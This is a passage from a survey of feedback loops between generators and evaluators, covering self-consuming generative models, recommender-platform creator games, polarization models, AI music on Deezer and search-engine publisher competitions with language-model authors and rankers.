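A single taste vector can't represent users who want different things. Zhao and colleagues keep tastes fixed but add random variation to the reward, to represent differences between raters and inconsistency within each one. With very many candidates, an output's success depends on the average of e^reward across raters, which gives extra weight to high rewards. Suppose every rater gives output A a reward of 1, while half give B a reward of 2 and half give it −2. The average of e^reward is 2.7 for A and 3.8 for B, so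 without real data B takes over, even though its average reward is zero.

This result relies on the questionable assumption that the variation is independent for each candidate, as though a different rater scored each one. Wei and colleagues suggest an extension in which each group of users chooses among all the candidates. In that version, B settles at about 24% of outputs. Raters who dislike B keep picking A and those who love B keep picking it, so their disagreement preserves some variety without any real data.

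Zhao and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of candidates K, the loop has a single endpoint if the share of real data exceeds 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two candidates and 75% for four. Their proof assumes that the variation has the same distribution for every output, which excludes divisive outputs like B. With unlimited candidates, any positive share of real data is enough, provided that the reference data include some of the highest-scoring outputs, the initial model isn't too different from the reference data and rewards are suitably bounded. The required share therefore rises towards 100% as K grows but drops to almost nothing when K is infinite, which suggests that the finite-K threshold reflects the method of proof more than the loop's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens below that threshold.

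Real data also protect against small errors in the reward. Without real data, if A's reward is 1.00 and B's is 0.99, the model ends up producing only A. Raising B's reward by 0.02, to 1.01, makes it produce only B. With two candidates and 75% real data, changing every reward by up to 0.1 can shift at most 2.5% of the model's probability.

### Malicious selection

Some users may deliberately pick bad outputs, for example because a competitor pays them to. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) proves that the average of e^r for genuine users still rises if malicious users' preferences correlate positively with those of genuine users. If the correlation is negative, the average may fall or oscillate.

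The loop can still serve genuine users when their preferences are negatively correlated with those of malicious users. Suppose genuine users' reward for A is 1 higher than for B, malicious users' preferences are the exact reverse, and there are very many candidates. If malicious users make up less than about 27% of all users, the model eventually produces only A. At 30%, A's share of outputs settles at about 93%, and at 50%, A and B are equally common.

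Wei and Zhang also find that adding real data doesn't restore the guarantee. Real data keep the share of each kind of output above a minimum, which limits the damage, but the selected part of the training data still reflects the malicious users' choices.

### An owner and a public who select in turn

Companies also filter outputs before users see them. In *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a model's owner selects some of its outputs and trains the next model on them. The public then selects from the new model's outputs, and those selections join the data for the next round. Both sides' tastes are fixed, and the original data shrink to a negligible share of the training set.

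The analysis describes three outcomes. If the owner and the public have the same favourite outputs, only those survive. If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives, even if each side also has favourites that the other tolerates. If none overlap, the owner's favourites survive, and the public's choices determine which of them become common.

The last result depends on how much the public's selections affect the next round. For their proofs, Falahati and colleagues set the next model equal to the owner's selection, which gives the owner priority. If each round instead starts from what the public selected, with very many candidates at both stages, it multiplies an output's probability by e^(owner's reward) and by e^(public's reward). The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the output with the highest total reward wins. For example, if the owner gives A 1.0 and B 0.9,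 while the public gives A 0 and B 1, then B wins even though the owner prefers A. Selecting first is therefore an advantage only if the public's choices have little influence on later training data.

The paper's experiment with GPT-2 is inconclusive. The owner preferred short responses, the public preferred responses of five or six words, and the model's responses settled at around four. But the paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so four words could be either a compromise between the two sides or the edge of the owner's range.

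Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the owner's and the public's favourites differ, no loop of this kind can have all of these properties:

- Outputs that only one side favours survive.
- Both sides have equal influence.
- The outcome doesn't depend on the initial model.

The theorem assumes that the original data become negligible, so it does not apply to loops that train on a constant share of real data. Such data can keep both sides' favourites in the training set and, under the conditions above, make the outcome independent of the initial model. But someone has to choose the real data, and that choice also affects the outcome.

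### Models trained on each other's selected outputs

Selected outputs can also end up in another developer's training data. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that each train on a mixture of real data, unselected synthetic data and outputs that people selected. The synthetic data can come from either model. For example, an image generator might train on captions from a captioning model, which trains on the generator's images.

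The two models provably converge to a single stable pair if both use enough real data. There is also a condition in terms of the factor εβ/γ from performative prediction. If the two models have equal factors, each factor must be below 1/4, rather than below 1 as for a single model, because a change in one model also changes the other's data.

More human selection may not help, even when the models converge. Retraining a single isolated model on more user-selected outputs brings it closer to users' tastes. When there are two models, selection for one also changes the other, whose outputs then return as training data. Zhang and colleagues show that this indirect effect can strengthen, weaken or reverse the benefit. In their experiments, more selection sometimes made alignment worse.

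Suppose users of the image generator mostly select vivid images. The captioning model trains on those images and starts to write vaguer captions. The image generator then trains on the captions and becomes worse at following detailed requests. If users care more about the lost accuracy than the added vividness, their own selections have made the generator worse for them. Developers who look at only one model's training data might not notice the cause, since users still select the best of the images offered in each round.

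## Recommendation platforms: creators, users and the ranking system

The developers in the last section retrained a model on the outputs that users picked. On platforms such as YouTube and Spotify, the creators are people and companies who decide for themselves what to post, with or without a generative model's help. The evaluator consists of a ranking system that chooses what each user sees and the users themselves, whose tastes may change. Each creator's exposure also depends on what the others post, so creators' responses to one another can keep the loop from settling even if the ranking rule and the users' tastes never change.

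### Creators who chase each other

Researchers usually model a recommendation platform as a game among creators. Each creator chooses what to post, the platform allocates exposure by a fixed rule, and creators switch if another choice would bring them more exposure. A pure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each creator makes a single choice instead of randomizing.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, describe a game with no pure equilibrium. Two creators each post one of three videos, and the platform shows each user whichever posted video that user likes better. These illustrative ratings follow their pattern:

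| Video | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

B wins two of the three users against A, C wins two against B, and A wins two against C. The creator who is behind can therefore always take the lead by switching videos, and the other can then do the same. If both post the same video, each gets at most 1.5 views on average and could get 2 by switching. This is the Condorcet paradox again, with users in place of annotators.

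Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no ranking rule can meet four fairness conditions, always show something, and have a pure equilibrium in every game. The conditions include giving equally liked items equal exposure and showing a user's favourite more often than the rest.

### A rule that sometimes shows nothing

The proposed solution, the Shapley mediator, does not always show a posted item. At each visit, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, then picks at random among the posted items that the user rates at least that highly. If there are none, the user sees only the app's ordinary content.

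In the example, two creators who post different videos now expect 1.0 views each, whichever videos they choose. If both post the same video, they expect 0.6 views each. A creator who duplicates the other's video therefore gains by switching to a different one, and after that neither can gain by changing videos.

The same thing happens in every game under this rule, because the game has a potential function, a single number that rises by exactly as much as the gain of any creator who switches. With a finite number of items, this number can't rise forever, so every sequence of improving switches ends at an equilibrium. GAN training may have no potential function. The guarantee holds only if creators move one at a time. If both creators post A and switch to B at the same time, neither gains, and they could keep switching together.

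Stability makes users worse off in this example. With A and B posted, a third of visits show no video, and users' total satisfaction falls from 2.0 to 1.36 if an empty slot is worth nothing to them. In an example from the paper, total satisfaction instead rises from 2 to 2.145, because the best-match rule rewards a creator for narrowly winning two users, while the Shapley mediator rewards the same creator for pleasing one user a lot. In the worst cases, creators' self-interest can reduce users' total satisfaction by an unlimited factor under either rule.

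### Competing on quality

Creators also choose how much effort to put in. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, prove that no pure equilibrium exists when the platform always shows each user the best match and higher quality costs more to produce. If two creators tie, either can win outright by improving slightly, and if one is ahead, that creator can save money by cutting quality to just above the rival's.

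A mixed equilibrium exists, in which creators choose quality at random. Suppose that two creators compete for one user, who views the higher-quality item. A view is worth 1, and an item of quality p costs p to make. In equilibrium, each creator picks a quality uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An item of quality p then wins the view with probability p, so every choice earns zero profit on average.

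More competition lowers quality in this model. The best item has an average quality of 0.67 with two creators, 0.60 with three and 0.50 with very many, because each extra creator makes it less likely that any one of them will recover the cost of good work.

When users differ, creators may also specialize. Jagadeesan and colleagues represent tastes and content as vectors, with an item's length standing for its quality and its direction for its genre. The cost is the length raised to a power β. For two equally large groups of users whose tastes are at an angle θ, an equilibrium where everyone makes the same genre exists only if

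β ≤ 2 / (1 − cos θ).

The limit is 2 for unrelated tastes (90°) and 4 for tastes 60° apart. If costs rise more steeply than that, serving both groups well with one item is too expensive, so creators specialize in different genres. They can then earn a profit, because fewer rivals compete in each genre. The paper doesn't examine whether creators who adjust step by step would reach any of these equilibria.

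### Serving users well without settling

Users may do well even if creators keep changing their content. In *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023), a platform shows each user the K most relevant items, users choose among them with some randomness, and creators earn in proportion to users' satisfaction. If every creator follows a no-regret learning rule, average satisfaction over time falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction of order 1/log K. Like the averaging results in performative prediction, this bound doesn't require the creators' choices to converge. It shrinks slowly, though, since halving it requires squaring K, for example from 10 items to 100.

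Payment rules affect which users get served. Suppose ten creators share the views of 95 sports fans and 5 travel fans. If all ten make sports videos, each gets 9.5 views. A creator who switched to travel would get only 5, so nobody switches. Yao, Li and colleagues show in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (2023) that many common payment rules have this weakness. They consider rules that reward better content and never reduce the total payout when an item improves. In some plausible settings, every equilibrium under such a rule loses at least 1/K of the achievable welfare.

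Their alternative reduces the total payout for an audience when too many creators compete for it. If the ten sports creators had to share a payout worth 45 views, each would get 4.5, and one of them would gain by moving to travel. These "backward rewarding" rules, which include the Shapley mediator, also give the game a potential function. The platform can design the rule so that this function equals whatever measure of welfare it chooses. Any change that benefits the creator who makes it then also raises welfare, although creators may stop at an equilibrium that isn't the best one.

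### When users change too

The games so far hold users' tastes fixed. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, let users and creators both move. Every user and creator is a vector of length 1, and the inner product of two vectors, between −1 and 1, measures how much a user likes a creator's work. In each round:

1. The platform shows each user one creator, picked with probability proportional to e^(β × inner product). A larger β favours relevant creators more strongly.
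2. A user who likes the work moves towards the creator's vector, and a user who dislikes it moves away.
3. Each creator moves towards the users who saw the work and liked it, and away from those who disliked it.
4. The model rescales every vector to length 1.

Suppose each user moves along the direction of the creator they see by 0.1 times the inner product of the user and creator vectors. A user 60° from the creator moves to about 57.6°, while a user at 120° moves to about 122.4°. Exposure therefore widens the gap between users on either side of 90°.

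Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator always has some minimum chance of reaching every user, the platform polarizes from almost any starting point. Everyone ends up in a single cluster or in two clusters with opposite tastes, no matter how many dimensions taste had initially. The theorem also assumes that steps are small, that creators move slowly relative to users, and that each liked or disliked item has some minimum effect on a user.

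The proof first shows that the clusters sustain themselves, because a user who sees work from the opposite cluster dislikes it and moves away from it, back towards their own cluster. It then shows that from almost any other state, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to such clusters. Since every recommendation has a positive probability, the whole sequence eventually occurs.

This argument shows almost nothing about how quickly polarization happens. With 50 creators and β = 1, the minimum chance of any particular recommendation is about 0.27%, so the guaranteed minimum chance that 100 users all see the required creators in a single round is about 1 in 10^257. Simulations of that size were fully polarized after 1,000 rounds, although they didn't meet all of the theorem's conditions. The usual pull between users and creators must therefore produce polarization long before a lucky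 sequence of recommendations would.

The second cluster depends on the assumption that users move away from what they dislike. This assumption may fit partisan politics better than music, because it's unclear what the opposite of a genre such as jazz would be.

### Which recommendation practices slow polarization

Platforms often show users some random items to explore their interests. In this model, the practice promotes polarization because it guarantees every creator a minimum chance of reaching every user, a condition the theorem requires. Rewarding variety within each user's recommendations doesn't prevent polarization either. When creators reach similar mixes of users, they move in similar directions.

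Showing each user only the k most relevant creators works better. With n creators, some states with n/k clusters (rounded down) last forever once the platform reaches them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it will reach them, so Lin and colleagues ran simulations with 50 creators, 100 users, ten dimensions of taste and β = 1. They measured polarization by the average absolute inner product between creators, which equals 1 when all creators are identical or opposite.

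| Creators eligible for each user (k) | Polarization | Variety in a user's recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 (all) | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Fifty creators with random styles would score about 0.27, so showing only the best match preserved nearly all of the original variety between creators. However, each user then saw only one kind of work, and the platform as a whole stayed varied because different users saw different kinds. With all 50 creators eligible, users saw some variety, but only because the platform sometimes showed them work from the opposite cluster.

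Excluding only the creators a user is predicted to dislike led to severe polarization, while a much stricter cutoff, at an angle of about 45°, reduced it. Polarization was also weaker when some of a user's features, such as age, stayed fixed, which may be one reason real platforms look less polarized than the model.

Lin and colleagues repeated the simulation with starting vectors fitted to MovieLens, a dataset of real film ratings. Less targeted recommendations again polarized the platform faster. The later changes in users and creators were still simulated.

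Exploration may have a benefit that this model leaves out. In *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024), creators keep to their own topics but choose how often to post. This game has exactly one pure equilibrium if costs are convex, and several standard learning rules converge to it.

More accurate recommendations can reduce how much creators post. In an example with two creators and two users, each user has a preference of 1 for a different creator and 0 for the other. If the platform ignores these preferences, each user sees their favourite half the time. With a targeting strength of 3, they see their favourite 95% of the time, but with linear costs both creators post 82% less. This is because each creator's fan is nearly certain to see them anyway, and extra posts do little to reach the other user.

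### AI as a competitor and as a tool

Generative models add a creator whose ability depends on other creators' work. In *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) first treat AI as a separate competitor whose output grows with the total amount of human work it can learn from. Creators share the audience in proportion to how much they produce, adjusted for quality.

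This game has a single pure equilibrium, which standard learning rules can reach, if AI output grows at least as fast as the audience when human output increases. In the simplest case, the audience is fixed and AI produces as much as all humans combined. Half the audience then goes to AI, and with linear costs human output also halves. AI output falls with human output, so AI can't drive humans out altogether.

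The loop can become unstable when creators can use AI themselves. Yao and colleagues construct a game with two creators and several topics in which the best responses never settle:

1. Creator A switches to AI, and B, facing tougher competition, puts in less effort.
2. With less human work to learn from, A's AI gets worse, and A returns to manual work.
3. B now has good material for an AI and switches to it, so A puts in less effort.
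4. B's AI gets worse in turn, and B returns to manual work.

With only one topic, a pure equilibrium exists if the growth rates meet a further condition. At that equilibrium, the creators with the highest costs use AI and the most efficient keep working by hand. In simulations with 100 creators, those with higher costs were more likely to use AI at other equilibria too. As AI improved, total human output fell, but each remaining human creator produced and earned more on average because weaker competitors had left manual work.

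These results assume that AI content costs nothing and that AI learns only from the current round's human work. If AI also keeps learning from past work, human creators may not survive in the market. In the dynamic model of *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024), human creation eventually stops on every topic, and creators can only delay this and earn what they can before then.

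### Sharing work with the platform's AI

Creators could protect themselves by refusing to let a platform's AI learn from their work. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025), the platform pays a fraction ρ of its AI revenue to creators who share, in proportion to what they contribute. With everyone's quality fixed, a creator gains by sharing if ρ is greater than

own quality / (total human quality + quality of the AI trained on the others' work).

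Large creators are more reluctant to share because they have more audience to lose. But the threshold payout above which a creator gains by sharing falls as others share, so sharing can spread. Suppose nine creators have quality 1 and a tenth has quality 0.5, the AI's quality equals the total quality it learns from, and the platform pays out 10.3%. At first only the small creator gains by sharing, because its threshold is about 5% and the others' is 10.5%. Once it shares, the others' threshold falls to 10%, and they share too.

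Every creator then earns 45% less than if nobody had shared. Half the audience has moved to the AI, and the payments offset little of that loss. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this kind of cascade to the prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is stable because a creator who stopped sharing alone would lose the payments and still compete with an AI trained on everyone else's work.

### Paying for work made by hand

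Platforms often can't tell whether a person or AI made an item, which makes it hard to pay for human work directly. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) studies bonuses that depend only on an item's revenue. In the model, each creator belongs to a niche and can make an item for it by hand at some cost. Using AI is free, but the item it produces falls in a random niche, and it produces items for some niches too often and for others too rarely. An item earns more if its niche has few items relative to its audience.

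If the platform pays a fixed bonus for every item whose revenue reaches a threshold, then at equilibrium no creator strictly prefers manual work. Suppose every creator in some niche did. That niche would hold all their items plus some from AI, which is more than its share. Any niche that paid better would also keep all its creators, so it would hold more than its share. Any niche that paid worse would be even more crowded. But the niches can't all hold more than their share, because each creator posts only one item.

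But manual work doesn't disappear. Where creators still work by hand, the extra revenue just covers the extra cost, so they would do equally well with AI. A bonus for manual work draws in more creators until crowding cancels the advantage of working by hand. Chaimanowong shows that well-chosen bonuses can increase human output and raise the platform's profit.

Other bonuses leave no equilibrium. In one of Chaimanowong's examples, which doesn't need AI, an item costs 0.8 to make and earns 0.6 if everyone posts, and the platform adds 0.2 to any item that earns more than 0.6. If everyone posts, nobody gets the bonus and each creator loses 0.2, so some stop. Revenue then rises above 0.6, the bonus returns, and everyone wants to post again. The cause is the jump in the bonus at the threshold, like the jump that made retraining alternate between 0 and 1 in performative prediction. If the platform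 sets a bonus for each niche in advance, regardless of how crowded the niche becomes, an equilibrium always exists.

### Measured responses to ranking changes

The results so far come from theory and simulation. Field evidence confirms that creators respond to exposure, but it rarely follows the ranking system's response as well. Yao, Liao and colleagues, four of whom work at Meta, summarize three findings from large platforms in their paper on creator productivity:

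- Hu and colleagues (2024) found that creators on a leading video platform made significantly more videos when their work received extra exposure, without a loss of quality.
- Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment on a video-sharing network. Recommending popular videos increased viewing but could reduce the number of videos people made.
- On Instagram, creators posted more often when the recommender sent them more traffic. Sending more to popular creators often made less prominent ones less active.

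The summary gives no effect sizes, and a confidentiality agreement covers the details of the Instagram finding. All three findings concern how much creators produce, while most of the games above concern what they produce. The findings show how creators react to a change in exposure, so they are evidence for one direction of the loop.

Evidence from Facebook covers both directions but is less rigorous. In January 2018, Facebook began to give more weight to posts that prompted interactions such as comments and emoji reactions. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents in which one Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

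Facebook later revised the ranking. An angry reaction had counted as much as five likes, but Facebook lowered this weight in steps to zero in September 2020, the Washington Post reported in 2021. Posters and the ranking system therefore both adapted, which is evidence of a feedback loop. But the 80% figure is one team's estimate, with no comparison group, and it doesn't show whether the party became less negative after the revisions, so we can't tell from this episode whether the loop was stabilizing.

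### AI music on Deezer

The music streaming service Deezer has used a detector since the beginning of 2025 to find fully AI-generated tracks, which it labels and excludes from its recommendations and editorial playlists. By August 2026, it had excluded more than 42 million tracks, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

Uploads kept rising anyway, and by July 2026 AI tracks made up more than half of Deezer's daily uploads for the first time, as Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*. In October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day. These tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If 85% were still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks would be 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

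Fraud may explain why excluding tracks from recommendations hasn't stopped the uploads. Someone who uses bots to play a track doesn't need Deezer to recommend it. Deezer withholds royalties for the fake streams it detects, but uploading costs little, and the same track may earn money on other services. Uploads might have grown faster without the exclusion, and Deezer's figures include no comparison that could test this.

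In July, Deezer announced that it would remove tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for several months. In October, it announced a setting, due by the end of 2026, that lets users hide AI music from search results. The figures therefore show that the platform's rules changed and the number of uploads grew, but not how uploaders reacted to those rules.

Listeners are also part of the evaluator, and most have trouble recognizing AI music. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. In the 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that October, nearly 57% had at least one. The two percentages describe different groups, and a single track was enough to count, so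 the 57% figure is compatible with AI music making up a small share of streams.

The surveys give mixed evidence on whether exposure makes people like AI music more or less. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people who said they had never heard fully AI-generated music fell by 7 points to 32%, and the share of streaming users willing to try it out of curiosity fell by 5 points to 61%. In the United States, the share who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points to 37%. This pattern is consistent with people tiring of AI music, which would tend to restrain the feedback loop.

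Differences between countries suggest the opposite. Brazil has the highest share of people who believe they have heard AI music (63%), and Brazilians are also the most positive about it. Neither comparison isolates the effect of exposure, since news coverage, musicians' protests and national attitudes to technology could all affect the answers. Tracking the same listeners as their exposure changed would be better evidence.

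## Search engines: publishers who rewrite for the ranking

Website owners compete for exposure much as creators on recommendation platforms do, but mostly by editing their pages. Researchers study this competition as a repeated game. In each round, the search engine ranks the publishers' documents for a query, and all the publishers see the ranking and may edit before the next round. The publishers are the generator and the ranking function is the evaluator. Publishers don't know the ranking function, so past rankings are their main evidence of what ranks well.

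### Copying the winner

In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) ran this game with 52 students, who competed for course credit. The game covered 31 queries over eight rounds, with five or six students per query and texts of up to 150 words. The ranking function scored texts on how well they matched the query and on general signs of quality. An exact copy of another text was ranked last, but students could copy parts.

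The students' main strategy was to imitate the last winner. The researchers looked at documents that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning, and measured features such as the share of query words they contained. Over the rounds, these documents moved closer to the winning documents on each feature, whether they had started above or below them. Students whose documents won tended to leave them alone.

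This is sensible when publishers don't know the ranking function. Suppose documents differ in one respect, such as how often they repeat the query, and scores rise up to some ideal value and fall beyond it. If documents at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 compete and the one at 0.6 wins, the ideal must lie between 0.2 and 0.9. Both losers should move towards the winner, which may already be at the ideal. Raifer and colleagues prove that this behaviour is an equilibrium if each publisher tries to minimize its worst-case regret. The real ranking function didn't have a single peak, but the students behaved as if it did.

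The competition showed no sign of settling in eight rounds. Most students held first place for at most three rounds in a row. The competition didn't measure how varied the documents were as a group. Goren and colleagues ran later competitions with 100 students for *Driving the Herd* (2021). According to *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025), they found that copying leads to herding, which can leave less material relevant to the query.

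### One set of authors, two ranking rules

Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, ask when such competition settles. In their model, each author writes about one topic and users read only the top result. Authors move one at a time, and each makes any change that would bring more readers, without thinking ahead. Game theorists call this better-response dynamics.

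The following example adapts their construction. Out of every 1,000 searches, 510 are about football, 250 about cooking and 240 about gardening. The four authors can write pages of these qualities:

| Author | Football | Cooking | Gardening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose that the search engine picks the top result at random, with probability proportional to quality. A, B and C start on football and D on cooking. They could then make these moves:

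| Author who moves | From | To | Readers before | Readers after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | Football | Cooking | 182 | 200 |
| C | Football | Gardening | 227 | 240 |
| D | Cooking | Gardening | 50 | 192 |
| B | Cooking | Football | 250 | 255 |
| C | Gardening | Football | 48 | 146 |
| D | Gardening | Cooking | 240 | 250 |

Every move helps the author who makes it, yet after six moves everyone is back where they started. The game has two equilibria, so the cycle isn't inevitable. If D rather than C had made the second move, the authors would have reached an equilibrium immediately, and if they move in random order, they eventually reach one.

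If the engine instead always shows the best page on the topic, then from the same start C has no readers and moves to gardening. After that, no publisher can gain by moving.

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that better-response dynamics always settle under this best-first rule. Part of the reason is that an author who is alone at the top of the most popular topic can't gain by leaving it, so the best page on that topic never gets worse. The argument for the other topics is more complicated because the game has no potential function. Under proportional rules, the dynamics can cycle in some games whenever the best possible page scores more than twice as high as the worst.

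Publishers can settle into an equilibrium that serves users poorly. In the example, the best-first rule has only one equilibrium, where B competes with A on football while cooking and gardening readers get pages of quality 0.2. The average quality users see is 0.61. Under the proportional rule, one of the two equilibria has B on cooking and D on gardening, and its average is 0.86. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (2017) had already proved that ranking by probability of relevance, which is the best policy for a fixed set of documents, can be suboptimal once publishers react.

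On recommendation platforms, the same best-first rule could make creators keep changing their content in response to each other forever, because one video served several users with different tastes. That cannot happen here because each page has a single quality on a single topic. But if publishers compete for several queries with one document, an equilibrium again need not exist, as Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) prove in *Competitive Retrieval*.

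The best-first rule can also fail when publishers care about keeping their original text. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. Suppose two publishers start equally far from what the query asks for, first place is worth 1 to each, and a full rewrite subtracts 0.7. If both rewrote fully, each would win half the time and lose 0.2 on average, so one would do better to return to its original text. The other could then drop most of its changes and stay just ahead, which would tempt its rival to overtake it again.

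Smoother rules help in this setting because a tiny edit no longer decides who gets all the exposure. In a second paper, *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics* (2024), Madmon and colleagues prove that no-regret learning converges if exposure is proportional to a concave function of relevance, so that each further gain in relevance adds less to the score. Proportional rules can therefore cycle when publishers jump between topics, but some guarantee convergence when publishers adjust their text gradually. To choose a stable rule, a search engine needs to know what publishers can change and how hard those changes are to make.

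### Ranking for variety

Search engines can try to counter copying by rewarding variety. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) shows that such rewards can fail to produce variety, or can remove the equilibrium.

Suppose half of the people who search for "jaguar" want the car and half want the animal. Place pages on a scale from 0 (only about the car) to 1 (only about the animal), and let relevance be 1 minus the squared distance from what the user wants. The ranking rule xQuAD gives extra credit to pages that serve users whom the pages above have served badly. If the first page is at 0.5, its relevance is 0.75 for both groups, so they are equally underserved. The second page then also does best at 0.5, where it adds 0.19, compared with 0.125 for a page only about the car. Reinman and colleagues prove that whenever users'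 interests are symmetric around their average, every publisher's best choice is the same middle document, whatever the others do.

If 75% of users want the car, symmetry no longer holds, and a game with three publishers and equal weight on relevance and coverage has no equilibrium. Another rule, xMMR, rewards pages for differing from those ranked above them. Under it, two publishers have an equilibrium in which their documents differ, but three publishers may have none.

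The problem with xQuAD is that it ranks pages by a blend of overall relevance and added coverage, while publishers in the model gain only from the value their page adds at its position. Reinman and colleagues propose ranking by that added value instead, which they call utility-induced ranking. The first publisher then writes the best single page, the second writes the best addition to it, and so on, and the result is always an equilibrium. For the 75–25 query, the three publishers end up at 0.25, 0.75 and 0.25.

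This doesn't guarantee variety, since all pages still end up in the middle on the evenly split query. The model assumes that publishers know the ranking function and that their interests match users'. Even if an equilibrium exists, publishers who edit by trial and error may not find it.

### Language models as authors

Repeating competitions among students is slow, so Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues built CSP, a simulator where language models play the publishers. Each player has a persona, such as an English teacher, and sees recent rankings. In one experiment, four players based on the same small Llama model competed for 30 rounds on each of 30 queries. The researchers compared them with students who had played seven rounds on 15 queries under the same ranking function.

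The language models seemed to copy winners too. When the winner changed, the new winner's document was increasingly similar to the previous winner's. The language models' documents were more alike than the students', though duplicates were only slightly more common. After seven rounds, students had an average of 3.8 distinct documents out of four, and the language models had 3.75 or 3.6, depending on the prompt.

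The models' documents were also better written. Three crowd workers classified each top-ranked document as valid, keyword-stuffed or spam. On average, 2.3 to 2.7 of the three called a language model's document valid, compared with 2.05 to 2.15 for a student's. But the models' documents were slightly less relevant to the query.

The language models made smaller and smaller edits over 30 rounds, so these competitions seemed to settle. Five-player games between Gemma models ended with only about 2.5 distinct documents. Telling Llama players not to copy kept more documents distinct, but their quality and relevance were lower. All the players in each game ran on the same model, so some of the similarity may come from the shared model rather than from competition.

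In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) also trained the model that writes the documents. Their method, reinforcement learning from ranker feedback, simulates competitions and uses the highest- and lowest-ranked documents from each round as the chosen and rejected examples for DPO.

The best agent, based on a small Mistral model, won 75% of rounds against untrained agents using the same model and 60% against untrained agents using other models. Chance would give 20%. When the training pairs came from rewrites with no competitors, the win rate against other models was only 29%, so the best agent had learned more than what the ranking function rewards. The method worked less well with Llama, whose trained agent won 24% of rounds against other models, no more than its best rival.

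The trained agents' advantage was largest at the start. By round 30 the untrained agents had partly caught up, which the researchers attribute to herding, and all the documents had become fairly stable. The trained agents also kept more of their original content in most rounds, so their success didn't come from abandoning it.

### CHASE: 20 rounds against a fixed ranker

The ranking functions in those simulations compare a document with the query. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, instead use a language model as the ranker, and measure whether its rankings stay related to quality. Each round works as follows:

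1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks 5 to 10 documents for each query.
2. A simple statistical model compares the top tenth of all documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability and number of citations, and picks the five that best distinguish them.
3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrites about 29% of the other documents so that these five features move towards the winners' averages. The instructions forbid inventing facts.

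Claude Haiku 4.5 grades the documents' quality every five rounds. The experiment covers 20 queries in each of six domains, including shopping, news and debate.

The ranker in CHASE never changes, so the results cover only one direction of the loop, like the experiments on overoptimizing a fixed reward model. They can show how documents change in response to an LLM ranker, but not whether retraining that ranker would correct the problem, start a cycle or cause drift. The same limit applies to the CSP and RLRF results, where the document authors adapt to each other but the ranker stays fixed.

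At the start, documents that more closely matched the current winning profile were slightly better on average. The main result is that this correlation between match and quality had fallen in all six domains after 20 rounds, by 0.018 to 0.107, with an average of 0.068. In the shopping domain, for example, it fell from 0.110 to 0.063.

Quality hardly changed in several domains and rose in shopping. Documents also didn't become much more alike. Their average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, fell from 0.731 to 0.720 in shopping and rose from 0.626 to 0.628 in debate. This differs from CSP, where authors could read and copy the winning text. CHASE's rewriter receives only target values for a few features, so documents can match on length and readability while their content stays different.

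Gao and colleagues also rewrote documents towards random targets in three domains, to check whether rewriting alone had weakened the correlation with quality. The correlation rose slightly in shopping and debate but fell by 0.036 in news, about a third of the 0.104 fall in the main experiment.

The effect is real but modest, since the profile was weak evidence of quality even at the start. Part of the fall is almost automatic, because rewriting moves both good and bad documents towards the winning profile, which makes a close match weaker evidence of quality. This is a problem for a ranker that relies on those features, even if no one writes worse documents.

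### Competing for citations in AI answers

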